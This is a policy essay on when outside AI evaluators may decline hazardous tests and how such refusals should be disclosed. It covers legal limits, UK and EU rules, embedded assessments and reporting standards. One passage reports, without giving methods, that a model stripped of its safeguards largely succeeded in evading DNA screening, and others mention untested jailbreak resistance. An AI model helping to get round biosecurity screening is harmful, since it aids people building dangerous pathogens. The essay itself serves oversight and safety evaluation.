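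This would reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose one evaluator considers the test and, if that evaluator declines, a panel of three decides by majority whether someone else should run it. Each person again has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A hazardous test would then go ahead about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when the developer can try eight evaluators in turn. A valuable test would be lost only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining risk is that the first evaluator wrongly accepts a hazardous test, so it would be worth having a second person check any decision to accept one of the most hazardous tests too.

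The arrangement would not help if a developer refused all outside access to its model. Only a law could change that.

### Where the law has already decided

In a few subjects, the law settles part of the question before anyone weighs benefits and hazards. SecureBio, for example, already has to follow export controls. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so an evaluator might need a licence to show an answer key to a foreign colleague in the same office. Published information is mostly exempt, but an answer key written by experts may contain unpublished know-how.

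America's Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as secret unless the government declassifies it. The government has long held that this includes information private citizens work out for themselves, an idea known as "born secret", though the courts have never fully settled how far it applies. An evaluator that wrote questions and answers on nuclear weapon design could therefore create material it had no right to share.

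The government has therefore done some of this testing itself. Anthropic announced in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, had been assessing its models for nuclear risks. The two also developed a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, so Anthropic got a safeguard without holding the agency's secrets.

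The industry and public-body views largely agree on tests involving classified material. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas. Thurnherr and colleagues say that private organisations would find it difficult to develop tests with classified material at scale, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some fields.

The ban on child sexual abuse material leaves the least room for judgement. Better protections can make a biology test acceptable, because the main danger is usually that the answers will leak. But producing an abuse image is itself a crime, so an evaluator without legal authority has to decline any test that would produce one, even on an isolated machine that is wiped afterwards.

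### Britain's plan for authorised testers

According to *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), an account by the campaign group CARE, the ban also prevented developers from testing whether a model could produce such images, because they risked criminal liability.

To get round this problem, the British government proposed changes to the Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reported that the changes would let ministers designate approved testers, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for abuse images online. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests related to tools for generating abuse images. The changes would widen this into a power to create legal defences for authorised testers against a range of offences. They would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made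 or shared without consent, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

The government also planned a group of experts in AI and child safety to oversee the testing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The group would make sure that testers protected sensitive data and did not leak illegal images, and it would support researchers, who could find the work distressing. The scheme therefore combines several kinds of authority, with the state choosing the testers, the testers doing the work, and the experts overseeing it.

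The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create such images, but in August the official text still marked it as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. The testing defence depends on further regulations from ministers, and it is unclear whether they have made any. Developers and charities therefore cannot assume that the Act alone makes their tests legal.

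A similar scheme for hazardous biology would instead reduce the number of evaluators, because most biology tests are already legal and only authorised bodies could then run them. That could weaken the unilateralist's curse, because fewer organisations could make the mistake of running a hazardous test. But it would also exclude some specialists and give more power to whoever granted authorisation. A narrower scheme could require authorisation only for the most hazardous material, such as questions that would belong in the top set in BioTIER.

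### Can an evaluator decline a test that is required?

An outside evaluator can normally decline a test before it signs a contract, because legal duties to test usually fall on the developer, who then has to find someone else. Britain's testing defence would not change this, since it would protect people who choose to run a test without obliging anyone to run one. After signing, the evaluator's right to decline depends on the contract, so an evaluator that wants a right like SecureBio's should have it written in. A government institute probably has less freedom, because ministers can set its priorities.

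The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether the access offered was enough. The Code's rule against keeping test logs without permission is clearer, and a breach would give an evaluator strong grounds to stop.

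The version of the Code published in July 2025 also covers a developer that searches early and still can't appoint a qualified outside evaluator. The developer must treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. If every qualified evaluator refused, this provision would probably apply, and their refusals would make release harder to justify without forbidding it. But the Code doesn't address refusals over unsafe handling of test materials, so it doesn't distinguish a developer that found every evaluator too busy from one whose protections they all rejected. Regulators should be less willing to excuse the second developer, because it is responsible for the missing evaluation.

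Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text that calls for four layers within each company's system: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The article's description does not cover an outside evaluator declining part of the work. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

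Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that the accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap also matters for refusals. If a careful evaluator declines, the accord appears to let a company replace that evaluator with one that asks fewer questions about security.

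The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep this promise even if its auditor declined every hazardous test. The short deadline may help evaluators, because a company that needs an auditor's signature before the end of the year has a reason to accept a clause letting the auditor refuse tests. At least one signatory already works with an evaluator that reserves this right, since Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, along with METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

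An evaluator that declined a test could also tell the board committee why, and the directors could then press managers to improve the protections. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with boards, which would stop managers from describing a refusal over security as a scheduling problem.

Firmer rules may replace voluntary promises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. A law requiring outside testing would need to say what happens when an evaluator declines. If the developer could then skip the test, it could avoid scrutiny by having poor protections. But if it needed that particular evaluator's agreement to release the model, the evaluator could block a release by mistake or threaten to block it to get better terms.

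The law could avoid both problems by keeping the duty to test and requiring the developer to fix the protections, accept a milder test that still answered the question, or let a public institute run the test at a secure site. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could negotiate access for outside evaluators, which would make the evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. They also suggest that the institutes could temporarily take on some of the evaluators' legal liability, because uncertainty about liability can push a small organisation into accepting an exploitative contract.

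## How can outsiders tell whether a refusal was justified?

Regulators, board members and the public can only question a refusal they know about. But an evaluator that declines a test may have good reasons to keep quiet, because the explanation can itself help people do harm. For example, if the evaluator said it stopped because the model had done worryingly well on an easier version of the test, attackers would learn which model to use. Thieves would learn where to look if it said it stopped because the developer keeps readable logs for months.

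Leaving a dropped test out of a report also misleads people. Someone who finds nothing about virology in a safety report may assume that the model passed a virology test. And an evaluator that dropped a test to please a client would publish the same report as one that dropped it for security.

### Four kinds of gap

A test can be missing from a report because the evaluator declined to run it, ran a milder version instead, ran it but removed the result, or never thought of it. Each reason supports different conclusions.

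| What happened | What a reader may infer | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | Somebody proposed the test, and the evaluator objected to running it | Anything about what the model can do |
| Modified | How the model does on the milder task | How it would do on the original task, without evidence linking the two |
| Run, then redacted | A result exists, and the evaluator knows it | Whether the result was reassuring |
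| Never considered | Nothing about the model | That the risk is low |

A regulator that learns of a redacted result can ask to see it. If the evaluator declined the test, there is no result, and the regulator would have to arrange a new test. A modified test is probably the most misleading of the three if the evaluator doesn't mention the change, because the reader sees a score and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

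Evaluators already face a similar problem when a model refuses to answer. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 would score less than 10 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and would look far less knowledgeable, so SecureBio reports refusals separately. Tests that an evaluator refused to run should also be reported separately, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a low score.

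Readers can distinguish a declined test from one that nobody considered only if the evaluator recorded its plans beforehand. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to say whether they registered in advance, in public or with a credible third party, what results would change their conclusions. An evaluator could register its list of planned tests in the same way, and the third party could later compare the list with the report.

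### Do any reporting rules cover a declined test?

Four sets of published rules bear on the question, and none of them requires an evaluator to report a test it declined.

SecureBio withholds information hazards and protected intellectual property from its reports. It judges what counts as an information hazard by using its BioTIER prompts or consulting outsiders. It says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

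These are strong rules for a test that has taken place, but they may also give a developer a reason to try to prevent one. If it can't hide a bad result, it could offer protections that no careful evaluator would accept. SecureBio's rule on redactions also doesn't require it to say which ground it relied on, so a reader could learn that a missing passage matters without learning whether it would help an attacker or a competitor.

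STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. Most of the criteria apply separately to each test in a report, so a developer could get full marks while leaving out a test that an evaluator had declined.

Yet STREAM does cover missing work within a test. A developer that used only some of the questions has to say how many there were originally and how it chose the subset. If it has no human baseline, it has to explain why, and the acceptable reasons include legal constraints and safety risks. It also has to report results under other important conditions, such as different safeguards, or state that it did no such testing. Extending these rules to tests that were left out entirely would be a fairly small step.

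McCaslin and colleagues also address explanations that are too hazardous to publish. The developer leaves out the sensitive details, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. In one of their invented examples, a developer discloses "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios, says that it can't describe them in detail because of information hazards, and adds that six American government experts confirmed its overall risk rating. Readers no longer have to rely on the developer alone, though they still have to trust the outside reviewers.

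The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information by audience. The public should generally get the research question, the scientific domain, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of experts and agencies can also see detailed threat models and methods. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets go only to those who need them, such as the developer. The tiers apply to completed tests, but an evaluator could also use them to decide what to say about a test it declined. It could usually name the research question and domain safely, because these are normally public.

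Some of the Forum's advice about what to disclose depends on the test result. It notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private when a model crosses a danger threshold. Both policies are sensible, but a reader who knows about them can treat secrecy as some evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

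Suppose 30 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. Evaluators withhold details for 80 per cent of those 30 models and for 10 per cent of the other 70. Details are then missing from 24 reports because the model is dangerous and from 7 for other reasons. A reader who sees a report with missing details can conclude that the model has about a 77 per cent chance (24 out of 31) of having the ability.

A refusal reveals less if the evaluator makes it before the test starts and bases it on the protections, because no result exists yet. Evaluators could reveal even less by announcing refusals in the same form for weak and strong models.

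*What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes selective disclosure, with as much transparency as possible by default. It comes from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Under the proposal, an evaluator that withholds a dataset should still explain how it made and checked the questions, and could publish harmless invented examples. Before sharing anything about ways past a model's safeguards, the evaluator should consider what someone could infer from it.

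ISED asks evaluators to report limitations and conflicts of interest but doesn't mention declined tests. Its distinction between the public, trusted bodies and developers would still work well for reporting declined tests. Evaluators could tell the public the domain and the kind of protection that was missing, give a government institute the full reasons, and tell the developer the exact weakness so it can be fixed.

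The omission is part of a wider problem. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for a standard summary of how an evaluation was done, found that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

### What SecureBio's reports disclose

SecureBio's posts on two OpenAI models show how much an evaluator can reveal without publishing anything dangerous. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio gives the dates of its access, says that the content filter was off, and reports the model's refusal rate on each question-and-answer test. It also explains when a result can't support a conclusion. GPT-5.5 refused fewer high-risk BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so the comparison is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave in public use.

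The same post discloses that SecureBio did not systematically assess how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to get past them. SecureBio says it is therefore uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards, and it includes that uncertainty in its overall conclusion. But it says only that concerted jailbreaking was not a focus, without explaining why. A week may have been too short, or the team may have thought that successful jailbreaks would produce answers too hazardous to keep. Even a clear account of a gap can therefore leave readers unsure whether the evaluator declined a test or never planned it.

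SecureBio's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests describes the most alarming result, the evasion of DNA screening, without naming the method or the screening algorithm. But it says that the version of the model without safeguards succeeded on the large majority of attempts, so readers can judge roughly how serious the finding is. The algorithm's maker would need the details, and could get them privately under the Canadian approach.

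SecureBio also says it had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol but, "for simplicity", presents results for only the likely release version and its counterpart without safeguards. This shows that evaluators sometimes leave out results for reasons unrelated to security or commerce, and that they can explain such a choice in a sentence.

Neither post lists any tests that SecureBio declined, or says that it declined none. A standard line such as "the evaluator declined no proposed tests" would make this clear. If evaluators routinely included it, regular readers would notice when it was missing, even if a contract stopped the evaluator from explaining why.

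Readers of two METR reports can at least tell how much they are taking on trust. The report on AI agents inside four companies opens with METR's standard statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is more detailed. It says that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, and that METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

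### What can embedded assessors publish?

Evaluators who work inside a company see more than they can publish, so their contracts largely determine what outsiders learn. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for how these evaluators should report their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set their own terms.

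In October, Anthropic gave a team of six from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which handles some of the most hazardous test materials and is therefore more likely than most evaluators to refuse a test. SecureBio would need similar freedom to publish its reasons.

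OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also include terms for resolving disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

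However, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They probably cover refusals, since having to decline a test because of weak protections is a limitation on the evaluator's work. OpenAI could still treat the details of the weakness as confidential.

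Publishing a plan in advance also helps outsiders. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its staff plan to assess during the six-week pilot, what they expect to publish and what conditions they will work under. When the final report comes out, anyone can compare it with the plan and ask about whatever is missing.

Both pilots examine whether models behave as their developers intend, so they will probably involve fewer hazardous answers than a biology test. It is not yet clear how either company would apply its terms to a dispute over, say, how virology questions are stored.

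### When a redaction is commercial

A redaction can be hard to check even when the company gives its reason, as a recent exchange between Anthropic and Parliament shows. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's October assessment of AI research at the company. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

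The letter at least makes the reason clear. Evaluators could do the same in their reports by labelling each redaction as security-related, commercial or both.

Confidentiality also has benefits. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it is valuable that developers can share technical details with third parties that will not pass them on. Without confidentiality, evaluators would see less. When a result is redacted, the public can rely on an evaluator that has read the missing passages. But a refusal puts the evaluator's own judgement in question, so somebody else needs to review it.

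### Why other evaluators can't easily check

A new international group of AI evaluators has rules that largely prevent it from reviewing other evaluators' refusals, although evaluators might seem the natural reviewers because they understand both the science and the pressures. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the plan for the group. NTI convenes it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and SecureBio provides technical input. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological tests of AI.

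They may discuss only already lawfully public information, and only in general terms. They may not share unpublished test questions, evaluation data or system configurations, or any exact prompts or ways of getting past safeguards. These limits are easy to defend because a group that passed hazardous questions between four jurisdictions would create the danger that a right to decline is meant to prevent, and might break export controls.

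But the limits make it hard to tell whether one organisation's test fills a gap left by another's. Suppose a British evaluator declines a test of practical virology, and a Chinese evaluator publishes a low score for the same model on a test with a similar name. The group's members can't compare the questions to find out whether the Chinese test measures what the British evaluator wanted to know. NTI acknowledges that better reporting can show whether evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but can't establish that two tests measure the same thing. Even changing a model's reasoning effort from "high" to "max" can affect its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting. Where published evidence doesn't support a comparison, the group plans to say so and identify the study needed.

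The same limits apply to refusals, so members can discuss a confidential refusal only after someone has lawfully made it public. Removing the names is not enough, because the group does not accept anonymity as grounds for sharing restricted information. The group also will not audit organisations' safety frameworks or certify tests of individual models. An evaluator that wants its peers' opinion on a refusal therefore has to publish something about it first.

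The group may still help by standardising what evaluators publish. It plans a shared reporting template with fields for a test's purpose, procedure, results, uncertainty and limitations. An evaluator could mention a declined test under limitations, but a separate field would be harder to overlook.

### A model statement

An entry for a declined test could be very short. The following example is an illustration, and the case is invented.

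> The evaluator declined one planned test in practical virology because nobody could confirm that the developer's cloud supplier would delete its copies of the questions and answers. It remains unknown whether the model, without its safeguards, can solve hazardous laboratory problems, and this cannot be inferred from the other scores in this report. A government AI institute reviewed the full reasons in confidence, without seeing the test questions, and agreed with the decision.

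The statement contains no biology that an attacker could use. It identifies the type of protection that is missing, so outsiders can compare it with what the developer says about deleting data, and the developer can dispute it. It also says what remains unknown, so readers won't mistake the gap for a pass.

If the weakness still exists, even this much information could help a thief, so the evaluator could leave out the cause until the developer has fixed the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach to vulnerabilities in models, with wider disclosure after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. But the evaluator should publish what remains unknown before the model's release, because customers and regulators need to know about the gap by then.

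An outside reviewer usually doesn't need to see the test questions, since a description of the material by category is enough to judge whether a promise to delete it is adequate. The reviewer does need to know who was paying the evaluator and whether the payment depended on the test going ahead, so that it can look for a commercial motive. It also has to be free to publish a disagreement, because its approval would be worth much less if it could only agree or stay silent.

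Evaluators should also update the statement if they later run the test under better protections. SecureBio already publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion, so it would not need a new procedure for this. A reassuring result would not prove the refusal was wrong, because the evaluator could not have known the result in advance and the protections may have been poor at the time.

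Yearly totals would let outsiders look for patterns they couldn't see in any single statement. Suppose an evaluator declined six of ten tests proposed for one developer's models and one of ten for another's. If both developers' tests were equally likely to be declined, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 6 per cent of the time. Outsiders could then reasonably ask whether the evaluator favours the second developer, though the first may just have worse security.
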